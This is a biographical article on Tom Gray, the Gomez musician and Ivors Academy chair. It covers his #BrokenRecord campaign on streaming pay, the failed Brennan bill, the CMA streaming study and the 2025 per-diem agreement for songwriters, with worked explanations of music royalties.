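# Tom Gray: Gomez musician and campaigner for songwriters' rights

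## Gray's career in Gomez and as a composer, and how songwriters are paid

Tom Gray (born 1977) is a British songwriter and composer from Southport in north-west England. He is a founding member of the rock band Gomez, which won the Mercury Prize in 1998. People outside music are more likely to know him as a campaigner. At the start of the first Covid-19 lockdown in 2020, he founded #BrokenRecord, a campaign about how little musicians earn from streaming. He chairs the Ivors Academy, the UK association of songwriters and composers. He stood for Labour in Brighton Pavilion at the 2024 general election and lost to the Green candidate.

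Gray's campaigns concern who owns a song, who owns a recording of it, and who gets paid when somebody plays it. He had already done several of the jobs involved, as a member of a signed band, one of its songwriters, and a composer for television and theatre.

### Gomez

Gomez formed in 1996. Ian Ball and Olly Peacock had played together since they were 14, and they met Gray and Paul Blackburn at college. Ball met the fifth member, Ben Ottewell, at Sheffield University. The American music guide Trouser Press lists Ottewell, Gray and Ball as singers and guitarists, with Gray also on keyboards, Blackburn on bass and Peacock on drums. Four of the five wrote songs. Newspapers often shorten Gray's role to "Gomez singer", as The Courier did in 2018, which can make him sound like the frontman rather than one of three singers.

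In the summer of 1996 the band began recording demos on a four-track machine in Peacock's father's garage in Southport. Stephen Fellows, who later managed them, passed the tapes to record labels. Gomez had played one concert by then. Instead of performing showcases in London, they had the labels come to a rehearsal studio in Sheffield, and more than 25 came over several weeks. In September 1997 the band signed to Hut, a Virgin label.

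Their first album, *Bring It On*, came out in April 1998 and won the Mercury Prize five months later. Each year a panel of judges awards the prize to one British album from a shortlist of 12. According to Jones in *Sam Fender wins Mercury prize*, it began in 1992 as a credible alternative to the Brit Awards, the record industry's more commercial ceremony. The 1998 ceremony took place on Wednesday 16 September at the Shepherd's Bush Empire in London, and O'Reilly (1998) covered it that night for The Independent in *Gomez a winner made in a garage*. Gomez had signed their contract exactly a year earlier. They beat the Verve's *Urban Hymns*, Massive Attack's *Mezzanine*, Pulp's *This Is Hardcore*, Robbie Williams's *Life Thru a Lens*, and albums by Catatonia, Cornershop, Asian Dub Foundation, Propellerheads, 4 Hero, Eliza Carthy and John Surman. O'Reilly gave the prize money as £20,000, while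 The Irish Times' *Mercurial music* (1998) gave it as £25,000.

Peacock told the audience that the band had made the album in his dad's garage, but after signing they had also recorded new songs and improved the mixes of the old ones at Parr Street Studios. Bookmakers had expected Gomez to win, although later writers, including Jones, count the win as a surprise. The Irish Times called Gomez the clear favourites, and O'Reilly described the Verve as favourites at 5-2 but gave Gomez shorter odds of 2-1. Gray does seem to have been surprised. "We had no idea," he told Woodlief (1998), in *Northern souls*, two months later.

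*Bring It On* peaked at number 11 in the UK. It had sold more than 400,000 copies in Great Britain by the time its successor was due in 1999, according to MTV News' *Gomez Predicts Talvin Singh For Mercury Music Prize Winner*. The BBC (2016) announced that listeners to its station Radio 6 Music had voted the album their favourite Mercury winner to date.

The band then reached their commercial peak in Britain. *Liquid Skin* reached number 2 in 1999, a collection of B-sides and other recordings reached number 10 in 2000, and *In Our Gun* reached number 8 in 2002. *Split the Difference* reached only number 35 in 2004. Virgin's parent company EMI then closed Hut, and Gomez asked to leave their contract. They signed to ATO, an American label, in 2005. Their next three studio albums, released in 2006, 2009 and 2011, all peaked between numbers 60 and 69 in the UK, though the band had by then built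 a substantial concert audience in the United States. Gomez kept touring until November 2019, when they played their last show so far, in Australia. They have never announced a split, and Ball and Ottewell still perform the songs as a duo.

### Composing for screen and stage

Gray had meanwhile built a second career as a composer. In August 2020, he told Parliament in *Written evidence submitted by Tom Gray (#BrokenRecord Campaign) (PEG0181)* that he composed for TV, theatre and film. His clearest screen credit is the score for the first series of *In My Skin*, a BBC comedy-drama. His speaker's biography from Wallifornia MusicTech, a music technology event, lists that score and extensive work in theatre. At that time, he was working with the Roald Dahl Society on a stage adaptation for younger audiences.

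In 2018, Gray told MPs at a hearing on live music that he was "also a media composer" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018). He feared that media companies would leave London after Brexit and stop hiring British composers to score their programmes. Most of his evidence, however, was about record labels.

### What Gray told MPs in 2018

The hearing took place on 30 October 2018, about 17 months before #BrokenRecord began. The Courier and other papers reported a claim made there that the major labels (Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies) no longer invested in developing new artists.

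Gray said that labels used to offer development deals, in which a young band got about £5,000, bought a van, drove around and improved, and the label had first refusal on signing them afterwards. Those deals disappeared when the record business collapsed between the mid-2000s and about 2011, and he said they had not come back even though the money had. Labels had also stopped paying for what he called "losing gigs", the loss-making concerts through which a new band finds an audience. Instead, they waited to sign people who already had a million Instagram followers or a streaming hit. This left young performers carrying all the risk, which Gray thought helped explain why so many new musicians came from wealthy families. He estimated that 80% of the musicians he met had been to private school, but said his evidence was anecdotal.

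DJ Target, a broadcaster and founding member of the grime group Roll Deep, gave evidence beside Gray and was more optimistic. He thought artists who could reach an audience without a label had more opportunities than ever. But he also described labels paying £100,000 for a streaming hit by someone who then turned out not to know how to perform on stage, which is close to Gray's complaint.

Later figures complicate the claim. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, calculated in its *Music and streaming final report* (2022) how much the major labels spend on "artists and repertoire", which means finding artists, signing them and funding their recordings. Adjusted for inflation, this spending rose from £103 million in 2012 to £235 million in 2021, or from 12% of revenue to 17%. Marketing spending fell over the same years, from £123 million to £95 million. These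 figures are hard to reconcile with a general retreat from investment in artists. They do not settle Gray's narrower point, though, because the total includes large advances to acts who already have a following, and so can rise without labels spending more on unknown bands.

He made a second argument that day, which drew less press attention but matters more for what came later. The majors had been allowed to buy music publishers, which represent songwriters. Songwriters who wanted a bigger share of the money therefore depended on publishers to negotiate with record labels that had the same owner. Gray said the majors were not a cartel, but were too big for anyone to challenge on rates.

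He was right that all three majors run both a label business and a publishing business. The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, examined whether this holds down songwriters' pay. Complete Music Update, a trade news service, reported that it found the evidence inconsistent with the theory that the majors had tacitly colluded to suppress the publishing share. The regulator's *Music and streaming final report executive summary* adds that the share of revenues going to publishing rights rose from 8% in 2008 to 15% in 2021. That rise is good evidence that any suppression was not getting worse, but it doesn't show what share songwriters would have won if their publishers had been independent all along.

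The committee's report on live music followed in March 2019. It called for more investment in new talent, including from the music industry, according to DGWGO, a local news site.

### Two copyrights in one track

Every recorded track involves both a song and a recording, which UK law treats as separate property. Gray's argument about publishers depends on this distinction.

The song copyright covers the music and the words, though strictly each has its own copyright. It belongs at first to whoever wrote them, and lasts for the writer's lifetime plus 70 years. The recording copyright covers one recorded performance, and lasts for 70 years after release. Its first owner is the person or company that made the arrangements for the recording, often the label, which books and pays for the studio. A band that organises its own session owns the recording copyright unless it later signs it away.

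Gomez's own history shows that the copyright in a song is separate from the copyright in a recording of it. The American television drama *Grey's Anatomy* featured the band's recording of "How We Operate", which involved both copyrights. In a later musical episode, Kevin McKidd, one of the actors, sang the song himself, so the programme used Gomez's song but not their recording. When Gomez covered the Beatles' "Getting Better" for a Philips advertising campaign in 1998, they made a new recording but gained no rights in the song.

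Different businesses manage the two kinds of right. On the recording side, a label finds artists, pays for recordings, and promotes and licenses them to streaming services and others. In return, the artist either transfers the recording copyright to the label or licenses it for a period. Permanent transfer used to be the norm. The Competition and Markets Authority found that 66% of the major labels' new multi-track contracts in 2012 gave the label the copyright permanently, compared with 26% in 2021.

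Two intermediaries usually manage the rights in a song. A publisher promotes a writer's songs, licenses them and handles the paperwork. A collecting society, such as PRS for Music in the UK, licenses the songs of many writers at once and distributes the royalties, so a radio station or streaming service does not have to negotiate with each writer.

When someone streams a track, the service pays separately for the recording and the song. The recording money goes to the label, which pays the artist a royalty. The song money has two parts, because streaming both copies the song and communicates it to the public. The collecting society splits the income from public communication equally between the writer and publisher. The income from copying goes to the publisher, which pays the writer the share set by their contract. Each organisation along the way deducts its administrative charges.

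Under a record deal, the label often keeps most of the income, whereas under a publishing deal the songwriter always gets the majority, according to Complete Music Update. The way total income is divided between recordings and songs therefore matters to songwriters.

### Recoupment

Performers also have to wait for their royalties. In a traditional record deal, the label pays the artist an advance and covers the cost of recording. It then recoups this money by keeping the artist's royalties until they have covered the advance, the recording costs and certain other expenses, which often include tour support. If the record fails, the artist doesn't have to pay the label back.

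In an example from the Competition and Markets Authority, an artist receives an advance of £50,000 and the recording costs £15,667. The royalty is 25% of the label's streaming income, but 3.5 percentage points of that go to the record's producer, which leaves 21.5%. The artist's account starts at minus £65,667, and only the 21.5% counts towards clearing it. The label must therefore take in about £305,000 (£65,667 divided by 0.215) before the artist is paid anything beyond the advance. By then the label has recovered its £65,667, has paid the producer about £11,000, and has about £229,000 left for marketing, overheads and profit.

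How long this takes depends on the size of the audience. With a million UK streams a month, the regulator's artist starts to receive royalties in the sixth year. With two million, royalties start in the third year, and with half a million they never start.

Labels reasonably answer that most records lose money. The BPI, their trade body, says that only about one in ten of their investments breaks even. In the regulator's half-million case, the artist does fairly well, since the £50,000 advance is more than all the royalties the music earns in ten years. In 2018 Gray told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that tour support had left bands like his with "massive debt" to their labels. But he was sorry it had gone, because it had put them in front of an audience.

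### One route or two

A member of a band like Gomez who also writes songs has an income separate from the recordings. The collecting society pays the writer's half of the song royalties it handles directly to the writer, even while the label is still withholding all the recording royalties. Some contracts, however, known as 360 deals, give the label a cut of everything an artist earns. A bandmate with no songwriting credit receives only the recording income: the advance, royalties once the label has recouped, and a performer's payment when radio stations or shops play the track. Both can also earn from concerts and merchandise. Before the pandemic, live performance was artists' largest source of income.

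A songwriter who does not perform earns money only from the song itself, with no recording advance or royalty and no concert fee. Songs are also shared among more writers now, with the average number on the UK's 100 biggest singles of the year rising from 2.95 in 1999 to 4.77 in 2019. Over the decade to 2019, the number of songwriters receiving any income through PRS grew from about 36,000 to 62,500. Of those who earned something in 2019, 94% earned less than £10,000, a group that includes writers who also had performing careers.

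## The #BrokenRecord campaign on streaming pay, 2020 to 2022

The first Covid-19 lockdown stopped concerts and closed many of the businesses that pay to play recorded music. Musicians were left with their streaming royalties, and could see how small they were. Live performance had provided about 31% of musicians' earnings and audio streaming only 6%, according to figures that the minister George Freeman gave MPs in a later debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Copyright (Rights and Remuneration of Musicians, etc.) Bill* (2021).

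Gray started #BrokenRecord in response. He told Parliament that the campaign began "at the beginning of lockdown", which suggests late March 2020, though some accounts give April. The name was a joke about how often people had heard the complaint. HuffPost UK's *'Covid-19 Is A Watershed Moment'* (2020) reported that by May he was calling for a "streaming summit" where labels, streaming services and musicians would negotiate. By then the campaign had also raised more than £2,500 for two musicians' hardship funds. The Musicians' Union and the Ivors Academy backed a separate petition, #FixStreaming, which had collected over 10,000 signatures.

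Gray called streaming a "wonderful technology" when he spoke to MPs that November, and he did not want people to stop using it. He objected to how the industry divides subscribers' payments.

### Gray's figures

In August 2020, Gray sent written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into economic growth after the pandemic. His main calculation was that an artist on a 20% royalty earns about £1,000 from a million streams, because a streaming service pays the label about £0.005 per stream and the artist gets £0.001 of that.

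Official figures support this. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later found that an artist could expect about £12,000 from 12 million UK streams in 2021, or about £1,000 per million, and that fewer than 1% of artists had that many streams. Colin Young, an accountant who acts for artists, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that, according to his audit, one independent label had received £4,191 per million streams from premium subscribers and £884 per million from free accounts funded by advertising. A 20% royalty on the premium figure is £838, slightly less than the CMA's figure. An artist whose label is still recouping its costs receives nothing in any of these cases.

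Gray also wrote that songwriters receive around 10% of streaming revenue. The CMA put the 2021 share for all publishing rights at 15%, which songwriters split with their publishers. The two figures are consistent if publishers keep about a third of that share.

His most striking comparison is harder to support. He wrote that when a subscriber pays £9.99, record companies receive £4.58, while the artists that subscriber plays share only 46p. He took these figures from a Facebook post. The £4.58 is 55% of the price after VAT, and Tom Frederikse, a solicitor who gave evidence beside Gray, told MPs that 55% was roughly the usual share for recordings. The 46p is a tenth of £4.58, which implies an average royalty of 10%. Artists would get 92p at the 20% royalty Gray used elsewhere, and £1.07 at 23.3%, the average the CMA found in the major labels' new deals in 2021. The £4.58 also appears to be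 the total for recordings before the label pays the artist, in which case record companies would keep £4.12.

According to the same submission, major labels' contracts give artists "around 13%" of subscriptions. This is close to the official figures, since 23.3% of 55% is 12.8%. Gray attributed the gap between 13% and 46p to cuts taken by intermediaries in other countries, but he did not show how large those cuts were. Old contracts may explain some of the gap. He told MPs that artists who signed for a 9% royalty in 1988 could still be on that rate, and that labels still deducted 10% for records broken in transport, even from streams. The 13% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a new contract, but Gray did not give enough evidence for the 46p.

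He also argued that the value of each stream was bound to fall, because subscription prices had not changed in 12 years while the money was split across a growing amount of music. Spotify's average payment per stream had dropped from $0.007 in 2011 to $0.0038. A falling rate doesn't prove that musicians as a group earn less, because the rate also falls when subscribers play more music for the same fee. But the CMA described a similar pressure in 2022, with more artists competing for industry income that was broadly stable.

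### Two ways to divide a subscription

In his written evidence, Gray asked MPs to consider making streaming services change how they divide subscription money. Most services use pro-rata payment, which pools all the money and divides it according to each track's share of all streams. Gray preferred user-centric payment, which divides each subscriber's fee only among the music that subscriber played.

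Suppose two subscribers each pay a service £10 a month, and the service takes no cut. In one month, the first plays only act X, 90 times, and the second plays only act Y, 10 times. Under pro-rata payment, the £20 is pooled and divided by share of streams, so act X gets £18 and act Y gets £2. Most of the second subscriber's money goes to an act they never played. Under user-centric payment, each act gets £10.

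Gray expected the change to help niche genres such as jazz and classical music, and to keep more money with domestic artists. He also thought it would end a common fraud in which people set up accounts to play the same tracks thousands of times, because no account could generate more money than its own subscription fee.

The best test of these predictions came from France. Earlier studies by streaming services and others had contradicted one another, so the Centre national de la musique (CNM), a public body, designed a common method. Deezer, a French streaming service, applied it to its 2019 data, which covered about 2.5 million users a month. According to CNM's *Music streaming* (2021), the heaviest listeners were 31% of users but determined where 69% of the royalties went. Under user-centric payment, their share of the royalties would fall to 31%.

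The ten most popular artists would lose 17.2% of their royalties, or several hundred thousand euros a year each on average. Artists ranked below 10,000th would gain 5.2%, but this would be worth less than €10 a year each on average. Those in between would see little change.

Royalties would change more by genre, with classical music gaining 24% and rock 13%, while rap would lose 21% and hip-hop 19%. Gray was right about classical music, and jazz would gain too. But French-produced music would lose 1.8%, the opposite of what he expected for domestic artists. This may be particular to France, where local productions account for more than 70% of rap and hip-hop streams. The five largest distributors would slightly increase their share of royalties, from 87.8% to 88.5%. The CNM agreed that user-centric payment would make the existing method of fraud less effective, but warned that fraudsters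 might hijack inactive accounts instead.

Adami, a French performers' society, concluded in *Rémunération des artistes / étude user centric* (2021) that user-centric payment would clearly not improve artists' pay. *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market*, a study of 154,505 users, compares user-centric payment with "artist-centric" payment, which gives extra weight to artists who have a minimum audience. User-centric payment redistributed more money, and the artist-centric model did not significantly improve the pay of the professional artists it was meant to help.

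In May 2020, Gray told HuffPost UK that user-centric payment would be an ethical and cultural win even if it made nobody much better off. By November he still supported the idea but had stopped asking Parliament to impose it. He told MPs that governments probably could not rewrite private contracts between labels and streaming services, and he wanted MPs to concentrate on what performers received from their labels.

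### Equitable remuneration

By then, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee had opened an inquiry into the economics of streaming. Gray was one of three witnesses on the first panel, on 24 November 2020, and argued for equitable remuneration.

This right already applied to radio. When a station plays a recording, it pays PPL, the collecting society for recordings, which divides the money equally between the label and the performers. A small part of the performers' half goes to session musicians. The label cannot keep the performers' half to recoup its costs, and performers cannot sign the right away. Gray wanted the right to apply to streaming "to some extent", so that performers would earn something from the first stream, whatever their contract said. Session musicians, who usually got nothing from streaming, would also receive a share.

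Gray argued that streaming was replacing radio. He said that young people were listening to less radio and that performers' income from broadcasts was falling by about 5% a year. He also argued that much of what people heard on Spotify was chosen for them, as on the radio. He had often heard that algorithms picked around 30% of listening, though he had no firm figure.

Labels objected that streaming is not broadcasting, because listeners can choose what they hear. They also argued that the change might breach international treaties. Gray accepted the first point but said Parliament could still extend the right. He called the second "scaremongering".

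Gray used his own career as an example, saying he got nothing when someone streamed the Gomez album *Liquid Skin*. His 1997 contract promised him half the income when the label licensed his music to others, but the label treated a stream as a sale and applied his much lower royalty for records. He told MPs he was there to speak for younger musicians, who feared losing their places on playlists if they complained, and not to get more money for himself or Paul McCartney.

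### Public and political support

Gray also told the committee about a poll his campaign had commissioned from YouGov of a nationally representative sample of more than 2,000 British adults. After learning how the industry divided streaming revenue, 77% said artists were not paid enough, 76% said the same of songwriters, and 83% thought most record labels were paid too much. Under the existing system, 69% would not pay more for their subscription, but half of those would if the money went directly to the artists and songwriters they played.

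The poll had a sound sample, but one side of the argument paid for it, and respondents heard an explanation before answering. Its results are better evidence of what people thought after that explanation than of what the public already believed or what subscribers would actually pay.

In 2021 more than 200 musicians signed a letter asking the prime minister, Boris Johnson, to act. They included Paul McCartney, Kate Bush, Annie Lennox, Noel Gallagher, Chris Martin and the Rolling Stones, along with John Lennon's estate. Gray later said one aim was to have the competition regulator examine the industry.

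The committee published its report on 15 July 2021. It called for a "complete reset" of streaming and described artists' returns as "pitiful", according to Record of the Day's *MPs call for a 'complete reset' of music streaming to fairly reward* (2021). The MPs recommended equitable remuneration for streaming and a study of the major labels' market power. Complete Music Update's *UK Parliament calls for "complete reset" of music streaming* (2021) noted that they backed nearly everything that groups representing artists, songwriters and managers had asked for.

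### The Brennan bill

Kevin Brennan, a Labour member of the committee, then put forward a private member's bill, meaning one from an individual MP rather than the government. He was also a member of the Ivors Academy and the Musicians' Union. Brennan set out four measures in his opening speech, recorded in Hansard's *House of Commons* (2021):

- Performers would have a right to equitable remuneration from streaming.
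- Labels and publishers would have to tell artists and songwriters how people were using their music.
- Creators could ask a tribunal to adjust a contract that had paid them far too little compared with what their music went on to earn.
- After 20 years, creators could reclaim rights they had signed away.

Three of the four closely resemble requests in Gray's written evidence, which called for fair remuneration, regular audits and the return of unused rights. Music Business Worldwide's *Bill that would have hit record company profits in the UK rejected* credits his campaign with providing impetus for the bill.

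The major labels' trade body, the BPI, said that equitable remuneration would "dramatically shrink" the royalties available to labels and artists, and that the bill would cut investment in new talent. Independent labels were worried too. Jeepster, which released early albums by Belle and Sebastian and Snow Patrol, wrote that parts of the bill would destroy its business. Labels also said they could not plan their spending if artists might take back their rights after 20 years.

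The Association of Independent Music, which represents independent labels, had a different objection, as its analysis suggested that equitable remuneration would make the top 1% of artists richer at everyone else's expense. Popular acts would certainly receive much of the money, because they account for most streams. The CMA later found that the top 0.4% of artists accounted for more than 60% of UK streams, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Record labels welcome UK competition authority report on streaming*. Whether other artists would lose depends on how labels respond, for example by offering smaller advances. Gray accepted in 2022 that there might be "a few losers", but thought the change worthwhile because performers with old contracts would finally be paid something.

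Brennan replied that some record companies had profit margins of 20% and could afford the change. He also complained that labels kept asking for more evidence while failing to supply royalty data the government had requested.

MPs debated the bill on 3 December 2021. Freeman, speaking for the government, accepted that there was a problem but wanted more research and preferred a voluntary agreement with the industry. He promised a substantive response by September 2022 and did not rule out legislation.

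MPs never voted on the bill itself, although several reports said they had rejected it. Brennan tried to end the debate and force a vote, but lost by 28 to 59, with all 59 opposing votes cast by Conservatives. Conservative MPs then talked about copyright, Phil Collins and karaoke until the time ran out at 2.30pm. The bill made no further progress.

Before the bill failed, Gray wrote that it was "always unlikely to pass" but would be "a brilliant campaigning tool", because MPs everywhere now understood the issue. The government's research and talks continued and later led to a working group on creators' pay.

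### Were the labels making excess profits?

The CMA opened its study in January 2022. This was an important test for Gray, who had written in 2020 of the "super-normal profitability of streaming for major rights holders". Economists use this term for profits above what a company could make in a competitive market. Gray argued that labels no longer had to press, store and transport records but still kept most of the income. As evidence, he quoted Rob Stringer, head of Sony's music business, who had said in 2019 that margins were much better than in the last great era of profit 20 years earlier.

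The CMA's final report, in November 2022, did not support him. The CMA concluded that neither labels nor streaming services were likely to be making "significant excess profits that could be shared with creators", according to Complete Music Update. It also found that market concentration was not causing the problems artists complained of, and decided against a full investigation. The BPI welcomed the report as objective and evidence-based.

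Gray had already seen similar interim findings, published in July. In September he wrote in *How the #BrokenRecord campaign is fighting to fix the music industry* (2022) that the report contained some great facts but "fell badly short". In the same article he again described the labels' excess profits as the money that should go to musicians.

The CMA's finding is a serious problem for that argument. Rising margins, such as those Stringer described, can mean that a business is recovering from a slump, as the record industry was. If there is little excess profit to share, more money for performers would have to come from sources such as labels' ordinary profits, their spending on new acts, or higher subscription prices. But the CMA did not decide whether the existing split was fair. It said addressing creators' concerns would need policy measures other than more competition, which left the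 case for equitable remuneration open.

### The debt write-offs

The clearest financial gain for artists in this period came from the labels. In 2021 Sony agreed to pay streaming royalties to artists who had signed before 2000 and had still not recouped. The committee urged Universal and Warner in its report to reconsider their policies, as Legrand (2021) noted in *DCMS Report*. Neither company had followed Sony by the time of the Brennan debate, but Gray wrote in September 2022 that both now appeared to have done so.

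Gray called Sony's announcement one of his proudest moments. The manager of a New Orleans brass band had thanked him because its members, mostly in their mid-60s to 70s, would receive royalties from their old recordings for the first time. However, cancelling an old debt does not raise a low royalty rate, and Sony's policy did not cover contracts signed from 2000 onwards.

It is hard to say how much credit the campaign deserves. Sony acted after MPs had spent months hearing artists and their advisers criticise recoupment, so public pressure probably played a part. Gray shared the credit with the Black Lives Matter movement, which had drawn attention to the record industry's treatment of Black performers.

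There is better evidence of the campaign's influence in Parliament. During the Brennan debate, the Conservative MP Virginia Crosbie said she had received many emails from constituents supporting Broken Record and Fix Streaming. Freeman thanked the Ivors Academy for supporting Brennan. Gray sat on the Academy's board, so his campaign is hard to separate from the Academy's work. Together they helped turn a long-standing complaint among musicians into a parliamentary inquiry, a bill and a regulator's study, but they did not win a legal right to equitable remuneration from streaming.

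## Chairing the Ivors Academy and winning daily payments for songwriters

Gray became chair of the Ivors Academy in February 2022, two months after the Brennan bill ran out of time. #BrokenRecord had focused on performers' earnings from recordings, but at the Academy he represented songwriters. In July 2025 he secured a daily payment for them that he had first suggested about eight years earlier.

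### The Academy and Gray's offices

The Academy dates from 1944 and was formerly called the British Academy of Songwriters, Composers and Authors (BASCA), according to Music Week's *Ivors Academy chair Tom Gray marks 70 years of the songwriting ceremony*. The public knows it mainly for the Ivor Novello Awards, or the Ivors, which began in 1956. The Academy is not a trade union and has no power to make demands of labels on its members' behalf.

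Members elect a senate of 40 songwriters and composers, the senate elects a board from among its own members, and the board elects the chair. In late 2024 the senate chose 13 directors, including Gray, the singer Paloma Faith and the rapper Tinie Tempah, according to Music Week's *Ivors Academy unveils newly elected board including Paloma Faith, Tinie Tempah*.

Gray succeeded Crispin Hunt, who had led the Academy for five years. He suspected his election would cause "some uneasiness" in the industry, and promised in a statement printed in Music Week's *Tom Gray elected as chair of the Ivors Academy* that the Academy would remain a critical friend to it. Some accounts date this election to 2021, but the Academy's announcement of his re-election around January 2025, in Record of the Day's *Tom Gray re-elected as Chair of The Ivors Academy*, gave the year as 2022. He was still chair in May 2026,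 when he congratulated that year's Ivors winners, according to *CMAT, Rosalia, Lola Young, Sam Pender, Kano, Jacob Alon, Calvin Harris wins* (2026).

He also joined the board of the collecting society PRS for Music in 2019. New York Music Month's undated biography, *Tom Gray*, lists him as a board member of UK Music, an umbrella body. Its ten member organisations, listed in UK Music's *This Is Music 2026* (2026), include the Academy and the BPI, the labels' trade body that had opposed him over streaming.

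### The unpaid writing session

Gray himself gave the fullest account of the campaign for daily payments, or per diems, in *Tom Gray on the vital introduction of songwriter per diems* (Radcliffe, 2025), an interview that PRS published while Gray was on its board.

Labels often invite songwriters to spend a day writing with one of their artists. Traditionally, the writer got no fee and earned royalties only if the song came out. When Gray began attending the Academy's Songwriter Committee in about 2017, its members told him they were struggling. In the past, he said, even a B-side or an album track earned money because it was part of a product that people bought. Streaming services pay only for the tracks people play, so a writer without a hit single could earn very little even from a released song.

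Labels were getting more from these sessions because many songwriters now produce tracks in their own studios. A label could receive a high-quality demo, or even a finished production, for free.

The committee's members wanted payment but did not want to sign contracts or deal with lawyers. Gray had always received per diems on tour, and knew that theatre and film productions routinely budgeted for them too. He proposed the same for songwriters. In 2018 he drafted a letter to the major labels, and the committee's chair, Helienne Lindvall, signed it. The labels did not reply directly.

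The Academy tried again in March 2021 with an open letter, which appears in full in BroadwayWorld's *Andrew Lloyd Webber and More Sign Open Letter to Record Labels* (2021). Hundreds of people in the industry signed it, including the composer Andrew Lloyd Webber and the producer Giorgio Moroder. They asked labels to pay each songwriter at least £75 a day. They also wanted a record's non-performing songwriters to share at least four "points" (4% of the recording's net revenue) from the label's portion.

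Songwriters receive a per diem even for days that lead to nothing, but they earn money from points only if the record does. In 2020 Gray estimated that a label receives about £5,000 from a million streams. At that rate, four points would be worth at most £200, shared among the writers, but a hundred million streams would raise that to as much as £20,000. Points would therefore cost labels most on their biggest hits, whereas the cost of a per diem is small and predictable.

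Well-known artists took up both requests. At the 2023 Ivors, the singer Raye told label bosses that it was "an insult" to expect songwriters to work for free, according to the BBC's *Record labels agree to boost 'insulting' musicians' pay*. At the following year's ceremony, she called for per diems and a share of recording revenue, and she made similar comments at the Brit Awards. The singer-songwriter Myles Smith also supported per diems. Gray thought this publicity made a huge difference because it changed how the media covered the subject and gave him a mandate to push harder.

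### Into government

The negotiations took place in the Creator Remuneration Working Group, which grew out of the MPs' 2021 inquiry into streaming. The Conservative government announced the group in May 2023, and it began meeting in spring 2024. Its members came from labels, publishers, streaming services, collecting societies and creators' organisations. At the outset, the Council of Music Makers, an alliance that includes the Academy, asked labels to pay every artist a modern royalty rate and, after a set number of years, to start paying artists who had not recouped. "Unrecouped does not mean unprofitable," the council argued in *Creator Remuneration Working Group*.

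Gray also stood for Parliament in the July 2024 general election. He beat the comedian Eddie Izzard to become Labour's candidate for Brighton Pavilion, a seat the Greens held. He won 27.7% of the vote, about five points more than Labour's share there in 2019, but the Green candidate, Siân Berry, won with 55%.

Labour won nationally, and the new creative industries minister, Chris Bryant, took over the working group. In February 2025 Gray and the Academy's chief executive, Roberto Neri, brought it five requests, which Music Week's *Ivors Academy backs Raye and Chappell Roan in calling for sustainable future* set out. They included per diems and the four points. The Academy also wanted streaming services to reward composers of longer works, and to negotiate with publishers at the same time as with labels so that songs would get a fairer price. Finally, it asked the government for a legal way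 to adjust unfair contracts.

Gray later said he knew many of these requests were unrealistic. He focused on the per diem, which he called a "dignity payment", because he expected a Labour minister to understand it.

### What the labels agreed to pay

The government announced the result on 22 July 2025. Under the official terms in *New label-led measures to boost income for UK music creators*, Universal and Warner promised songwriters £75 a day plus expenses for sessions that their UK labels organise. Sony instead agreed to fund a songwriter support programme with the Academy, although several reports, and the introduction to Gray's interview, gave the impression that all the major labels would pay £75 a day. The BBC put Sony's fund at £100,000, to cover daily payments and broader support. If the Academy spent all of it on £75 payments, it would cover about 1,333 days of one songwriter's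 time.

Other labels have more freedom. The BPI and the Association of Independent Music recommend that their members pay songwriters' expenses, a per diem or other support. An independent label could follow this recommendation by refunding a train fare. The agreement also seems not to cover sessions that a publisher or an artist arranges without a label.

The major labels promised that their payments would be non-recoupable, meaning the labels would not later deduct them from the artist's royalties. "If it's recoupable, it's meaningless," Gray told Radcliffe, because somebody else ends up paying.

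In the Competition and Markets Authority's example of a record deal, 21.5% of the label's streaming income counts towards clearing the artist's debt. Suppose three songwriters each spend 20 days working on the artist's album, at a total cost of £4,500 in per diems. If the label could recoup this, it would have to take in nearly £21,000 more (£4,500 divided by 0.215) before the artist received any royalties. On a successful album, the artist would eventually pay the full £4,500. The label would bear the cost only if the album never earned enough to cover it. Gray did not want songwriters to gain at performers' expense, and he coordinated the request with the organisations that represent performers.

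### What £75 a day can do

Gray calculated that ten sessions a month would bring in £750. "It might not pay your rent," he said, but it might be enough to survive on. He imagined a songwriter from a working-class background spending two days a week working in hospitality and three in sessions, which would keep them in the business long enough to have a hit.

Ten sessions a month would come to £9,000 a year. This would be a big change for most songwriters, few of whom earned even £10,000 from PRS in 2019. But it depends on ten invitations a month from labels that pay, which an unknown writer is unlikely to get. For an eight-hour day, £75 also works out at only £9.38 an hour, below the adult minimum wage of £12.21 at the time. The Academy's 2021 letter had described the per diem as a way to cover costs rather than a wage. The figure was unchanged from that letter, despite four years of high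 inflation.

Ines Dunn, an Academy director who has written for Maisie Peters and Holly Humberstone, told the BBC that songwriters had been out of pocket before they reached the studio because they had to buy their own train tickets and lunch. She said the payments could help with costs such as childcare, but called them "a small step in a marathon". Simon Barber, who teaches songwriting at Birmingham City University, thought the payments would encourage people who could not afford to work for free.

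### What creators did not get

The per diem was one part of a package that also covered performers. Creators' organisations had asked for much more:

| What creators wanted | What the July 2025 package contained |
|---|---|
| Per diems for songwriters | £75 a day plus expenses from Universal and Warner, and a support fund from Sony |
| Four points on recordings for songwriters | Nothing |
| A modern royalty rate on old contracts | A meaningful response to renegotiation requests within 60 days, with no promise of a better rate |
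| Royalties for all unrecouped artists after a set period | Royalties on contracts from before 2000; only Sony, among the majors, extends this to newer contracts each year |
| Legal rights to adjust contracts and reclaim copyrights | Nothing |
| Streaming royalties for session musicians | Higher fees for new sessions, and more talks about streaming |

The Musicians' Union and the BPI had already agreed the increase in session fees in 2024. Their agreement raised the standard fee for a pop session from £130 to £182, but gave musicians nothing for streams of their existing recordings.

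The Academy welcomed the per diems as a landmark, and Gray described them as his first clear win there. On the same day, the Council of Music Makers, speaking for the Academy and its four partners, said that most of the fundamental problems remained, in a statement included in the Music Producers Guild's *Creator Remuneration Working Group Outcome* (2025). The Council was glad that unpaid sessions would end, but doubted that renegotiation would bring artists better terms when labels had not committed to change anything.

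It also doubted the labels' estimate that the package would be worth tens of millions of pounds to creators by 2030. It would take about 133,000 per diems of £75 to reach even £10 million, so most of the value would have to come from elsewhere in the package, such as support for older artists.

The BPI was more optimistic. Its chief strategy officer, Sophie Jones, told Music Week that more artists were succeeding under streaming than ever before, and that measures aimed at particular groups would help those with specific problems (*UK major labels commit to 'landmark step' of per diem payments*).

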